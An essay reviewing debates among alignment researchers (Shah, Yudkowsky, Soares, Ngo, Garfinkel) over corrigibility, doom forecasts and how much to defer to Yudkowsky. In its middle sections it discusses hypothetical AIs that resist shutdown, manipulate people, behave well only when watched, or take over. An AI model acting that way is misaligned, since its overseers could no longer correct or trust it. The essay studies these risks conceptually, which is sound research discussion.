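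Shimi, defending *prosaic alignment*, the attempt to align AI built with methods like today's, imagined founders of cancer research who believe that only very advanced mathematics could cure cancer, find the mathematics too hard, and declare a cure impossible. Another commenter thought a closer comparison was Yudkowsky worrying about ageing while people kept bringing him radiotherapy for cancer. The two sides disagree about the treatment in Shimi's comparison and about the size of the problem in the commenter's. To find out which comparison was closer, someone suggested asking people how likely an AI catastrophe would be if nobody did any more alignment research. If researchers on both sides gave similar answers, their disagreement would be mainly about methods.

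Shimi also said that every researcher he knew outside a core group at MIRI thought prosaic alignment was possible, even if very hard. One reply pointed out that this is weak evidence, because by the same standard most machine learning researchers could outvote the whole alignment field. Other replies noted that Yudkowsky hadn't called prosaic alignment impossible. He thought people were very unlikely to manage it in time.

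Ben Pace asked Shimi to explain how the work he was defending would lead to success. Shimi thought this had the burden of proof backwards but listed several projects he found promising, including work by Christiano, Armstrong, John Wentworth and Evan Hubinger. Bensinger answered that Yudkowsky had singled out Christiano and Armstrong himself and had liked Wentworth's idea enough to want it in MIRI's newsletter. MIRI helped pay for Armstrong's research and employed Hubinger. The two sides might therefore largely agree on which work was best, but they disagreed about whether even that work made much difference to humanity's chances. Bensinger thought Yudkowsky would express the same doubt about MIRI's own work.

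That is a good answer to the suspicion that Yudkowsky was favouring his own kind of research, but it doesn't address Shimi's point about credibility. A newcomer who hears from the field's founder that it has produced little of value is unlikely to realise that he admires some of its work.

Elsewhere Shimi went too far, writing that MIRI had contempt for experiments and for anything other than decision theory and logic. Bensinger called this obviously false. Shah replied that Bensinger was misjudging how MIRI looked from outside. Most of its public research was close to decision theory and logic, and Shah could recall only a few favourable remarks about experimental work. He didn't particularly agree with Shimi but wasn't surprised that someone could honestly believe this. Bensinger later apologised to Shimi for jumping to conclusions and agreed that explaining MIRI's views was mostly MIRI's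 job.

Shimi later posted his own apology, which he said Ngo had persuaded him to write. He called his earlier comments needlessly aggressive and uncharitable. He had taken "fake" to mean that researchers were knowingly pretending, but now thought Yudkowsky meant only that they were not attacking the problem directly enough. He also regretted making it harder for Yudkowsky and MIRI to explain their thinking in public.

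But he didn't withdraw his concern about readers. He wrote that his real worry was people who took Yudkowsky's and MIRI's statements as very strong evidence without looking at the arguments. He said he had attacked Yudkowsky because it was easier to criticise the "beacon of status" than "the invisible crowd misusing status". This is a fairer version of his complaint, since Yudkowsky can't control how much weight strangers give to his mood. Yudkowsky could, however, have made fewer judgments and given more reasons for them.

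### What an experiment can teach

The thread became more useful when people stopped arguing about contempt. One commenter predicted that MIRI's researchers would find almost any experimental result less informative about alignment than he did, and offered to bet on it. Bensinger made the same prediction, explaining that MIRI trusted reasoning from first principles more and trends less because it expected AGI to be a peculiar kind of AI rather than a continuation of existing AI.

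The commenter's example was whether larger models cope better or worse than small ones with data unlike their training data. He had guessed worse and was wrong, so the result taught him something. Someone, apparently Yudkowsky, replied that neither answer would have interested him, because an AGI will cope well with new situations almost by definition, and the danger is that its abilities will carry over to them better than its alignment does. He was more interested in a project by Redwood Research, a new organisation that was trying to train violence out of an AI's writing. Testing the AI on unfamiliar material might show what it had learned in place of "avoid violence".

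Yudkowsky dismissed the result about larger models on the grounds that it had no bearing on the problem he cared about. He didn't claim that he could have predicted it. Because he gave his reason, a researcher who thinks alignment will carry over about as well as ability can reject his judgement of the experiment and know exactly why. In November, Shah discussed with him whether alignment will carry over that well.

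### Shah's summary for his newsletter

On 6 November, Shah began by emailing Yudkowsky and Ngo his draft summary of their debate and asking whether he had misrepresented them. The draft introduced a list of steps as Yudkowsky's "main argument", and within three hours Yudkowsky asked people to stop using that phrase. That same day he wrote his prefatory note making the same request of all readers, so Shah's draft was probably one of the summaries that prompted it.

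Shah agreed to change the wording but asked what the main argument was, if there was one, because knowing it would help him and his readers follow the discussion.

Some of the other corrections were about substance. Shah had written that catastrophe would follow unless people found a way to constrain an AI's goals. Yudkowsky asked him to say "by default" instead, as he had asked Ngo to do when Ngo summarised him. Shah had also written that Yudkowsky found it plausible, though unlikely, that a limited AI could do enough alignment research to save the world. Yudkowsky said it wasn't plausible at all and compared it to asking for "nonwet water". Shah explained that he had taken "plausible" from Yudkowsky's comment on Ngo's document, where Yudkowsky called this one of the more plausible miracles.

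Ngo also had corrections. He disliked the term "narrow AI" because he meant any system too weak or too unambitious to destroy the world, which could include fairly general ones. Few critics go to this much trouble, and Shah's effort makes his remaining disagreement harder to explain as a misreading.

### Why alignment might generalise less well than ability

After the discussion moved to live chat, Shah asked why developers couldn't simply train an AI, over a wide range of situations, to do what people would call the right thing. His example was an AI that replies to emails and posts while users rate its answers. Yudkowsky replied that this training works only where the AI is too weak to fool the people rating it. He argued that an AI performing a pivotal act would be in situations unlike any in its training, where nobody could safely gather ratings because the first bad output would kill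 the raters.

Shah accepted that this gave no particular reason to expect safety, but he didn't see much reason to expect disaster either. He reminded Yudkowsky of his own example that a developer who trains an AI only on blue cars can't count on it being bad at driving red ones. A new situation therefore doesn't by itself make training fail. Yudkowsky agreed and said that humans had taken their abilities from the savannah to outer space. He claimed that an AI's ability to plan would carry over in the same way, but its corrigibility would not. Shah said this was the step he didn't understand.

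Soares later gave the most direct reason. Some patterns of thought help with every kind of problem, so training an AI on any problem teaches them. Human values aren't built into those problems, have no simple definition, and get much less direct training. Suppose an AI trains on 1,000 tasks. Getting around obstacles helps with all of them, but only 20 include a person who tries to stop it. The AI will learn a lot about getting around obstacles, but from those 20 tasks it might learn only to stop when someone is watching.

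Shah replied that a system trained to predict text from the internet also learns a lot about what people value, and that training on human ratings targets those values fairly directly. His reply weakens the claim that values get little training. But an AI can learn what people value without having those values itself, and Soares thought the hard part was getting a powerful planner to pursue any particular goal. Neither had evidence about what an AI much more capable than people would do. Shah needed less, because he claimed only that the outcome was uncertain.

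Yudkowsky also relied on the fact that MIRI and visitors to its workshops had looked for, but never found, a mathematical description of an AI that would neither resist being shut down nor manipulate people into shutting it down. Soares said that their 2015 paper had set out to show that the conflict between corrigibility and effective planning was only superficial, and that they had failed. Outsiders can read the paper, but a few people's failure to find a design over several years is only modest evidence that nobody will find one.

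Shah offered a possible counterexample. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, or CIRL, an AI doesn't know what people want and treats their behaviour as evidence. While it is unsure, it asks questions and avoids irreversible actions. Yudkowsky answered that once the AI had learned enough, it would stop listening and act on its conclusion. This is fine if the conclusion is right, but no one knows what starting assumptions would lead an AI from watching people to wanting what is good for them. Shah conceded that a CIRL agent would not let people shut it down by then. Shah had been using "corrigible" to mean something closer to learning what people want, and Yudkowsky told him, "speaking as the person who invented the concept", that he had never meant that by the word.

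Yudkowsky could reasonably mention his standing there, because the inventor of a term knows what he meant by it. In a later session he said that he had written down the idea behind CIRL in 2001, and that he would have noticed then if such learning conflicted with expected utility in a simple way. Shah didn't dispute that the two were compatible. He had raised CIRL partly to establish this, and he said he wasn't looking for credit.

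Shortly before Yudkowsky's remarks about 2001, Soares had tested Shah by asking him to state, in a way MIRI would accept, which problems remained for someone who planned to have an AI work out what people really want. Shah didn't share MIRI's view, but Soares called his account of it "passable", though not complete.

### Consistent stories and hopeful combinations

Shah said that Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence confused him most. He could agree at each step that people would need to solve some problem to guarantee safety, but not that everyone would almost certainly die without a solution. An uncharitable explanation, which he said he didn't believe, was that they assumed the worst wherever nobody had proved otherwise.

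Yudkowsky had said at the start of their chat that the other side was optimistic because they described their hopes so abstractly that the details could change without their noticing. In his view, they imagined a helpful AI handing over designs for molecular machines when asked how powerful it would be, but giving a hint to a mathematician when asked how safe it would be. He said that MIRI was the only group giving concrete examples and also by far the most pessimistic.

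Shah thought this was a reasonable suspicion but not true of him, and said he found stories of doom just as vague, because they left out how anyone built the superintelligence and why it was misaligned enough to kill people. When he asked for such a story, Yudkowsky described a descendant of DeepMind's MuZero that learns from video games, text, images and robots until it starts trying to manipulate people. Its makers recognise the warning sign but have no real fix, and others catch up with them. Shah found this concrete enough to follow, and doubted only that it would happen so fast and that the developers would do so little.

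Yudkowsky later claimed more generally that "any consistent reasonable story about underlying mechanisms" gives a less hopeful forecast than people get by freely combining the features they want. Shah replied that he didn't understand why this would hold for any such story.

A simple version of the claim is easy to prove. Suppose developers can choose between two AIs, and we score each out of ten. One gets 9 for power and 2 for safety, and the other gets 3 and 9. Someone who thinks of the first when asked about power and the second when asked about safety is imagining an AI that scores 9 on both, a total of 18, while neither real AI totals more than 12. In general,

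max(power + safety) ≤ max(power) + max(safety),

where the left side is the best total for any single design and the right side adds the best scores from different designs. The two sides are equal only if one design is best at both. A reader in the March session conceded that Yudkowsky's claim should strictly allow for such ties. But forecasts involve uncertainty, so the reader thought people should still expect consistent stories to be less hopeful, and that the claim stood as a general principle of engineering design.

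This is a good warning to careless optimists, but the inequality doesn't show how big the gap is or whether Shah had made the mistake. It also works in reverse, since a person who combines the worst features of several stories will get a forecast at least as gloomy as any consistent one. For example, a pessimist might imagine developers who are brilliant when they build the AI and incompetent when it starts to misbehave. The same reader granted that Shah was doing something more specific than freely combining features, but warned that one unchecked detail could let someone believe in a 5% chance of doom when doom was in fact certain. An unchecked detail could also mislead someone who believes that doom is certain.

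### Whether other people have a mainline

The subject came up again in MIRI's public question session on LessWrong in March 2022. Vaniver, a reader who had defended Yudkowsky's confidence in November, said that Yudkowsky seemed to speak from a complete and coherent picture of the world. He said other people often seemed to say things that were merely "not absurd", without drawing on a *mainline*, the one detailed course of events they thought most likely. He asked why, and acknowledged that Yudkowsky's coherence might be an illusion.

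Christiano answered that he also had a complete picture, made up of many possible futures with probabilities attached. He thought he could answer more questions with it than Yudkowsky could with his, because he gave odds where Yudkowsky would say that the future is hard to predict. He distrusted neat stories that explain everything. Shah said that when he called something possible, he meant that it happened in a meaningful share of the futures he had in mind. Speaking from a mainline, or single most expected future, seemed to him like keeping one hypothesis and discarding the rest.

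Arithmetic supports them, since a story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has about an 11% chance of coming true. Even if it is the most likely single story, a forecaster who relies on it will probably be wrong.

Soares said that he and Yudkowsky were instead complaining that people who think in terms of separate features can lose track of which features are compatible, like someone who claims to be imagining a number that is both even and odd. Such people need to give at least one example that has all the features at once, and pointing out that 14 is even and 7 is odd doesn't do that. Soares said he almost never saw anyone try to give such an example for a hopeful future with AGI. Wentworth added that the example needn't be likely, because its purpose is to check that the forecaster's assumptions can all be true together.

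Shah agreed that the technique was very useful but wouldn't have called it a mainline. He also said he had used it with Yudkowsky in November, when he worked through an example of AIs debating in ordinary language. Vaniver's contrast between people with a picture of the world and people without one had turned into a request for worked examples, and nobody opposed that request.

### Established researchers and newcomers

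One participant in the March session thought more people should find the flaws in their own proposals "instead of pushing the work to Eliezer". The participant compared those who don't to amateurs who design their own encryption and then ask an expert to break it. This is a well-known mistake in cryptography, because someone who can't break his own cipher has learned very little about whether others can.

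Someone, apparently Shah, replied that this didn't describe how established researchers worked. He said he tried to break his own proposals and disagreed with Yudkowsky's diagnoses of what was wrong with them. He usually didn't ask Yudkowsky because he didn't expect a useful answer, and earlier he hadn't expected an answer at all. He thought the same was true of others, such as Christiano and Ngo. Around the same time, Ngo proposed that people try to inhabit Yudkowsky's worldview for a while instead of continuing to argue with it, which would also require them to do the work themselves.

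These researchers didn't seem to defer to Yudkowsky. They could test his criticism against their own research, and they had colleagues who disagreed with him. They risked little by saying that they disagreed too. But if they rarely asked him about their proposals, they missed criticism that might sometimes have been right, and he had less chance to learn where his general objections failed.

Shimi wrote that he had mentored three newcomers who thought they needed very advanced mathematics to contribute to alignment, and that he had to persuade them otherwise. He blamed MIRI's influence, though in his apology he allowed that newcomers might be right to ask whether their skills suited the problem. He also said that several people had written to him privately to say they shared his annoyance, and that some of them felt Yudkowsky had dismissed their results without comment.

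A former member of MIRI's machine learning team came closer to describing their own deference. They still thought of MIRI as "the adults in the AI Safety room" and said that this had a disconcerting effect on their own optimism. This ties the change in outlook to who holds the view rather than to any particular argument. But someone who has worked at MIRI has also heard its arguments at length, so even here it's hard to say how much of the change was deference.

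One reader listed what Yudkowsky seemed to believe and reasoned about what people should do if he was right, but said they thought the danger less likely than he did. Another said Yudkowsky had made only minor direct contributions to technical alignment research, and someone replied that even researchers working on today's methods cared about corrigibility, which was his idea. Two posts linking to the transcript appeared within a week of its publication. One post's title was a question about what people would do if alignment were futile, and the other post made a positive case for prosaic alignment.

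Comments like these can show that some readers deferred and some didn't, but not how common either was. Shimi's three students came to him for help and may not be typical. His first comment got a lot of upvotes, which he took as a sign that he was right to air his frustration. Bensinger pointed out that people might have upvoted it because they shared the feeling or because they believed the claims, some of which were false. A private message is no easier to interpret, since a researcher whose work Yudkowsky has dismissed has reason to be annoyed whether or not Yudkowsky was right. Newcomers who believed him that the field was hopeless and went to work on something else had little reason to come back and comment.

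## The 2022 argument over how much to defer to Yudkowsky

Shimi worried about readers who accepted Yudkowsky's claims without examining his arguments. Yudkowsky had been telling people not to do this since 2007. But in the spring of 2022 he announced that humanity was almost certainly going to die, and by June researchers were arguing in public about how much weight to give his belief.

### Yudkowsky's advice against deference

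In "Argument Screens Off Authority", one of the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagined a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. If neither gives reasons, a listener should trust the geologist more. But if she hears their reasons and can judge them completely, it no longer matters who gave them. In symbols,

P(claim | argument, speaker) = P(claim | argument).

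This holds if the geologist believes the claim only because the argument is good. His belief is then evidence that a good argument exists, and a listener who has the argument doesn't need that evidence. Suppose that learning he believes the claim raises her estimate of its probability from 20% to 60%. If she then finds that his argument is worthless, and knows he had no other reason, she should go back to 20%.

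Yudkowsky admitted that nobody can do entirely without authority, because an expert is more likely to know of evidence on the other side. *Epistemic deference*, a short note, adds that anyone who wants to stop deferring must know the reasoning behind rival positions as well as their own.

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) attacks what he calls modest epistemology, the rule that people should nearly always move their beliefs towards those of experts or peers. He argued that an outsider can sometimes do better than the experts where nobody has much incentive to get the answer right. For example, when an ordinary light box didn't relieve his partner's winter depression, he tried far more bulbs, although he could find no study of the idea. In June 2022 he published a long list of reasons to expect disaster from AI. He wrote in it that the field needed people who could have produced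 such a list unprompted, and that merely agreeing with his wouldn't help.

A founder who says this can still end up with followers. Someone who decides to think for herself because Yudkowsky recommends it is already following his advice, and she will probably think about the questions he chose. His rule about arguments also helps only when people can see the argument. In 2021 he had told Ngo that he didn't know how to teach the Deep Stuff, and had declined to explain what separates humans from chimpanzees. On those points his listeners had only his reliability to go by, so his track record was relevant.

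### "Death with Dignity" and Garfinkel's six examples

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky posted an essay on LessWrong announcing that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity "die with dignity". Because he thought survival so unlikely, he proposed that people work to improve the odds and count each doubling of them as one unit of dignity. Raising the odds from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 counts the same as raising them from 1 in 10 to 2 in 10. He also warned against assuming something convenient just because humanity would otherwise be doomed, and against acting unethically out of desperation. Some readers wondered from the date whether he was joking, but he was serious about the odds.

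Effective altruists were already discussing deference in spring 2022. Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Deferring*, distinguished deferring to someone because they probably know better from deferring because others expect it. Joey (2022), in *Deference Culture in EA*, reported often meeting deeply involved members who had never investigated their chosen cause or career. Twelve days later, on 19 June, Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, discussed how much to defer to Yudkowsky on AI risk.

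Garfinkel, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, accepted that Yudkowsky had probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone and had developed many of the original arguments. But he concluded that people should defer to Yudkowsky about the size of the risk no more than to anyone else who was smart and had spent a long time on the subject. He worried that too much belief in doom would distort funding, make people anxious and make the community look like a cult. He had a stake in the question, since he himself put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage.

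Garfinkel gave six examples from Yudkowsky's past. Until at least 1999, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, to arrive suddenly by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. Garfinkel understood this to be much of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI, which hoped to build a superintelligence before nanotechnology arrived. In 2001, Yudkowsky apparently expected his small team to produce an AI beyond human level between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute was also designing a programming language, Flare, and promised in its documentation that Flare would solve problems no other language realistically could.

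Garfinkel counted those two as clear misses and the next three as overconfident. In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky had expected a few programmers with little computing power to write an AI that would soon take over the world. By the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%, but Garfinkel thought his arguments relied on a sudden takeoff that Yudkowsky hadn't shown to be likely. In 2016 Yudkowsky built an introductory talk around coherence arguments, such as the money pump. Shah, Ngo and Eric Drexler had since argued that these imply little about how future AIs will behave.

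Garfinkel's sixth complaint was that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken such mistakes into account. Garfinkel knew that Yudkowsky had disowned his work from before 2003, but found that he mostly discussed his failure to see how hard alignment was, not his bad forecasts. Garfinkel overlooked "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines", published six months earlier, where Yudkowsky had mocked his own 1999 forecast. That forecast also put a nanotechnology war before 2015. But Yudkowsky hadn't explained how the 1999 forecast affected his confidence in the new one.

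### What the examples prove

Yudkowsky's clearest failed predictions are also his oldest. One commenter compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly high-school essay of the kind that could embarrass almost anyone. Garfinkel disagreed, arguing that few people of about twenty decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then spend years trying to prevent it. He added that the forecast closely resembled the one Yudkowsky was making in 2022. Bensinger replied that acting on the belief was to Yudkowsky's credit, and that he would think less of a student who held an equally alarming view and did nothing. This reply defends Yudkowsky's character but doesn't make the forecast any better.

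Garfinkel called the examples cherry-picked and said that a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky. He thought the selection was fair because people already respected Yudkowsky highly and Yudkowsky often mentioned his own successes. Six failures are enough to show that Yudkowsky's record isn't spotless, but Garfinkel's conclusion compared him with other researchers, and Garfinkel didn't examine their records. An equally determined search might find six bad forecasts by each of them.

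He had predicted about a 50% chance that he would want to correct something, and he did. In a long comment after the discussion, he wrote that he hadn't supported his main conclusion well enough, and should either have defended it or offered the examples only as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. He would also have explained that he found them by reading old papers and mailing lists. He now thought the coherence arguments might have a more favourable reading, and that he might drop that example altogether. On takeoff, he wanted to claim only that the early arguments had been too incomplete to justify great confidence.

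He still thought the record showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. One person pointed out in reply that he had claimed to see this bias at every stage of Yudkowsky's career, but his two clearest examples both came from the beginning.

He also still thought that many people's views depended on who Yudkowsky was. He cited "Death with Dignity", which had caused a great stir although it contained no important new argument for doom. He couldn't imagine the same essay having nearly that effect if someone else had written it. Bensinger answered that it came after hundreds of thousands of words of argument in the 2021 conversations, so its readers weren't relying on deference alone. Another commenter asked how many of them had read those conversations, which were long and badly organised and lacked summaries. The commenter suggested that people might read the arguments on both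 sides and then defer to Yudkowsky about how to weigh them, perhaps because he was confident or referred to models he didn't explain.

That seems the most likely account of what happened to many readers. It is hard to detect because someone who has read both sides will feel that she has formed her own view, even if she copied her final probability from Yudkowsky.

In a footnote, Garfinkel suggested giving a lot of weight to the average view among smart people who had studied AI risk, but noted that people who choose to study it may be unusually worried about it. A reader suggested Soares as a second opinion, because he was very capable, had come to the subject much later than Yudkowsky and was about as pessimistic. Someone replied that MIRI was unlikely to have made Soares its director if he had disagreed. His agreement is therefore weaker evidence than that of somebody MIRI hadn't selected.

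### Ngo's defence of a mixed record

Ngo had spent much of the previous autumn questioning Yudkowsky's confidence, but he voted against the post and called its main conclusion "transparently false". In the comments, he argued that researchers with no failed predictions had mostly avoided making large claims, often because they hadn't had the early insights either. He thought proposing new ideas in an unexplored field was very different from forecasting next week's weather, and that anyone who did it would get some things wrong.

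Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident and said people should correct for it. But he thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, since no one can examine them all. He thought Yudkowsky had done extremely well by that standard. Effective altruists had moved a long way towards Yudkowsky's views in ten years, and Ngo considered this better evidence than anything in the post.

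Garfinkel replied that unusual originality and unusual skill at estimating probabilities are different abilities. He pointed out that the first person to take seriously the theory that Covid leaked from a laboratory isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it did. A pioneer may be attached to the theory, and may have been early only because he needs less evidence than others to be convinced. Garfinkel also thought the community had decided long ago to take AI risk seriously and now had to work out whether the risk was nearer 5% or 99%.

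Both men were right about the ability they had in mind. Yudkowsky's foresight about the problem is a good reason to read him and to consider his views on what to study next. It is a much weaker reason to adopt his number, because someone can identify a problem early and still badly misjudge how serious it is.

Ngo objected more generally to judging people by their calibration, meaning how well their probabilities match what happens. Some people report their own views, while others report all-things-considered views, which take other people's opinions into account. All-things-considered views will usually seem more accurate for that reason, but they add less that is new. Newcomers who defer to the people who seem most accurate may therefore be deferring to people who are themselves deferring. This is a real danger, but pointing it out doesn't help a newcomer who wants to know how likely doom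 is.

Commenters disagreed about whether confidence should count against someone who turns out to be right. One cited Yudkowsky's insistence in 2008 that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics was obviously correct. A physicist who shared that opinion answered that if it is correct, Yudkowsky deserves more credit for having been so sure. Another commenter said that a person who is 99.9999999% certain a coin will land heads reasons badly even if it does. Nobody can check the forecast of doom yet, so commenters had to judge Yudkowsky's confidence by his reasons or by older forecasts.

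### Two calculations that disagree by a factor of thousands

Shah said that Ngo was thinking like a researcher. Someone whose job is to find new ideas may not need exact probabilities, but other people have to make decisions now. Shah gave four examples of these decisions. Should funders move nearly all their biosecurity money to AI? What should newcomers to alignment read first? Should there be an organisation to improve Yudkowsky's health so that he could do more work? And should people try to solve technical alignment, or try something like creating a culture of secrecy inside AGI laboratories?

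Ngo thought very few decisions depended on these numbers. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of his biggest claims and should be only 45% sure. That would be a terrible result for a forecaster, but a grant-maker in a field as uncertain as alignment will rarely change her mind because of a factor of two. Someone else objected that in areas such as nuclear policy, each strategy might prevent a war or cause one, so a factor of two could reverse the decision.

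Shah answered that his differences with Yudkowsky were often much larger than that. Preventing a pandemic that would wipe out humanity matters in the long run only if AI won't wipe it out anyway. If the chance of doom from AI is 99.99%, this biosecurity work matters in only 1 in 10,000 futures. Shah's estimate was below 50%, so for him it mattered in at least half of them. The work is therefore worth at least 0.5 ÷ 0.0001 = 5,000 times as much on his figures as on Yudkowsky's.

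He had heard the 99.99% figure second-hand and acknowledged that the people who reported it might have misremembered, or that Yudkowsky might have been leaving out miracles. Bensinger guessed that Yudkowsky's all-things-considered estimate was less extreme, and someone, apparently Ngo, put it at about 95%. Shah replied that large differences would remain.

Ngo worked out an example of his own for the organisation to help Yudkowsky. He assumed that its value depended mainly on whether a few claims behind Yudkowsky's research were true, and that Yudkowsky would give them 90% and he himself 10%. Deferring entirely to one man or the other changes the organisation's value by a factor of nine. But nobody was proposing to defer entirely. Ngo imagined one funder who follows the typical researcher, and assumed that all of them agree with him, so she uses 0.1. A second funder halves Yudkowsky's 90%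 to correct for overconfidence, gives the result 30% of the weight, and gives the other 70% to everyone else:

0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205.

The second funder's estimate is about twice the first's.

Much of the difference between 5,000 and two comes from how much deference each man assumed. Shah compared someone who wholly accepts Yudkowsky's estimate with someone who wholly accepts his own, while Ngo compared two funders who both rely mostly on other researchers. Applying Ngo's 30% weight to Shah's example, without halving anything, removes nearly all of the gap.

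| Yudkowsky's chance of AI doom | Chance that biosecurity matters if he is right | The same chance with 30% weight on him and 70% on Shah's 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 36.5% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.3 × 0.0001 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 35.0% |

If someone defers partially to Yudkowsky, giving his view 30% of the weight, his pessimism can reduce the value of biosecurity by at most 30%. It therefore hardly matters whether his estimate is 95% or 99.99%.

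Averaging works very differently when the person being deferred to rates something as more valuable. Shah had also heard second-hand that Yudkowsky thought he could reduce the risk by perhaps ten percentage points if he had more energy and better project management. Shah guessed that Yudkowsky expected the rest of the field to manage no more than 0.01 points, even with full funding. That would make helping Yudkowsky 1,000 times as important as all other alignment work. Shah himself thought it was 10 to 100 times less important than that work. If all other alignment work counts as 1, then giving Yudkowsky's view 30% of the weight and Shah's 70% puts the value of helping Yudkowsky at 0.3 × 1,000 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 300. Nearly all of that total comes from Yudkowsky's estimate, even though Shah's has more weight. Ngo called these figures wild and possibly uncharitable, and said he didn't think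 Yudkowsky had ever claimed so much.

Ngo's calculation avoids this because it leaves out how much good the organisation would do if Yudkowsky was right. Shah objected to leaving that out. He said that if one person is 70% sure that the advocates of deworming children are right and another is 50% sure, they differ by a factor of only 1.4 under the same method, but a donor still can't tell whether deworming is better than giving poor people cash.

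An example shows when the omission matters. Suppose a funder can support the organisation or spend the same money on something worth 1, and that the organisation would be worth 7 if Yudkowsky is right. Ngo's first funder values it at 0.7 and turns it down, while the second values it at about 1.4 and funds it. If it would be worth 1,000 instead, both fund it. Ngo is right that a factor of two changes only close decisions. But a funder still needs to know whether the figure is 7 or 1,000, and to estimate that she would again have to choose whom to believe.

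### Combining plans instead of probabilities

Ngo eventually concluded that the crux was that he didn't want people to average probabilities at all. He thought they should instead ask what plan follows from each *worldview*, or general picture of how things work, and then find a compromise between those plans. Ngo (2022) set this out in full in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, less than a month after Garfinkel's post.

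His best example is a student considering applying to MIT. One adviser says she will very likely get in and very likely regret going. The other says she has almost no chance of getting in, but would very likely be happy there. If "very likely" means 90% and "almost no chance" means 10%, both advisers give her a 9% chance of getting in and being happy (0.9 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.9). But if she averages their answers to each question separately, she gets 50% for admission and 50% for happiness, and so a 25% chance of both. That is nearly three times either adviser's estimate, and it may lead her to put a lot of effort into an application that both would advise against.

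Ngo had seen the same mistake in the biosecurity example. Yudkowsky thought AI was by far the greatest danger, but Ngo inferred that Yudkowsky also thought money could do little about it. A funder who accepts Yudkowsky's view of the danger but keeps her own hopes about what money can do is acting on a mixture of views that neither of them believes. Shah replied that Yudkowsky's view did leave expensive things to try, such as paying important people millions of dollars to spend a week on the arguments.

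The student could also avoid the mistake by having each adviser combine the two probabilities before she averages the results. Ngo acknowledged this, but said that people usually average question by question. Averaging final values can also let a worldview that expects enormous payoffs determine every decision, as in the calculation of 300. Worldviews may also differ about what is valuable, with no common unit for comparison.

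Instead of averaging, he suggested imagining a parliament in which each worldview gets votes according to how useful its advice seems, and uses them on the decisions it cares about most. A funder with $10 million who gives Yudkowsky's worldview 10% of the votes might let it direct $1 million, perhaps to AI, and leave biosecurity largely to the others. Yudkowsky's worldview would value biosecurity at almost nothing, but that doesn't matter because it isn't setting the biosecurity budget.

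Shah accepted this as a reasonable way to defer and agreed that most of his calculations made little sense under it. But he pointed out that someone still has to choose the weights. Reducing a worldview's share from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the resources, and Garfinkel's post was about how large Yudkowsky's share should be. This is a good answer, because Ngo had changed how the weights are used but left open how to set them.

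Ngo replied that a worldview's weight should depend on how well its past advice would have worked, rather than on how accurate its probabilities were. Someone who gives a 50% chance of a breakthrough in nanotechnology within ten years and someone who gives 90% will probably both recommend working on it. Overconfidence therefore does little damage to advice. The main result of Yudkowsky's advice was that people started technical work on alignment much earlier, which Ngo thought both he and Shah would call good.

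Shah agreed that past advice would be the best guide if anyone could measure it. He rated it 7 out of 10 as an indicator of how much good an expert would do in future, but 1 out of 10 for how easy it is to assess. He gave stated beliefs 3 and 5 on the same two measures. He thought Yudkowsky's effect was probably good, but he couldn't say how many people would have worked on alignment without him. He had also heard several machine learning researchers dismiss the whole subject as something crazy from Yudkowsky.

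By the end, Ngo and Shah agreed that forecasts could serve as a rough guide to the quality of someone's advice. They still disagreed about how much it matters what weight each person's views get. Ngo said that doubling Yudkowsky's share of alignment funding would change little, because nobody knew how to use more money, and he wanted researchers to act on their own views anyway. Shah answered that money wasn't the only resource, and that doubling the weight on Yudkowsky's views could mean sending twice as many newcomers to MIRI's programmes or using political influence for different ends.

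*Making decisions using multiple worldviews* answers several other objections. Two worldviews may favor opposite things, but Ngo expected that people could nearly always find a compromise in practice, such as splitting a budget. People have less evidence about the quality of a worldview's advice than about its predictions, so he let them judge the advice by the predictions, giving more credit for being original and roughly right than for exact calibration. He admitted that a full theory of how worldviews should bargain would be very complicated, but thought people understood negotiation well enough to manage without one.

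The first of these answers is the weakest for AI. A funder can split a budget, but a laboratory has to either publish a discovery or keep it secret, and a government can't carry out a fifth of a ban on training large models. Yudkowsky's most distinctive advice was about choices like these.

A comment under the LessWrong copy of *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, apparently by Ngo, connects the idea to the 2021 conversations. Yudkowsky often had no strong prediction about any one feature of the future, and claimed only that no combination of features would solve alignment. Christiano and most other researchers thought some combination would. Averaging those two claims makes no sense, but people who hold them might still recommend many of the same projects. A reader suggested taking useful pieces from Yudkowsky's model instead of treating it as a black box. That is better for people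 who understand the pieces, because they can argue about them instead of deferring, but Ngo's method is for people who don't.

### Saying when one defers

In November 2025, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former insider, described his deference to Yudkowsky in *The problem of graceful deference*. When people asked him around 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he would explain how it could help to control advanced AI. He now wished he had told them that it was mainly because Yudkowsky worked on it, and because it seemed interesting and he knew mathematics.

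He still considered Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker about the danger from AI. But he thought that people who deferred to Yudkowsky had all made the same mistake of putting too much work into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build AGI. Everyone has to defer about most things, so he proposed that people say when they are doing it. Critics would then know whose reasoning to examine, and wouldn't mistake one person's view for several independent opinions. His sequel, *Tools for deferring gracefully*, adds that deference can cut people off from their own motivation to do the work.

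Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong writer on decision theory, asked why people had deferred to Yudkowsky at all on a matter they meant to spend their careers on. He listed strategic mistakes that had seemed obvious to him at the time. In Dai's view, Yudkowsky had encouraged others to build the technology by trying to win by building it, had wrongly believed that a small team could win such a race while taking extra care over safety, and had written so confidently that people deferred to him too much. Benson-Tilsen replied that each of these questions could take a career to master, and that he couldn't have done so as a young man starting out.

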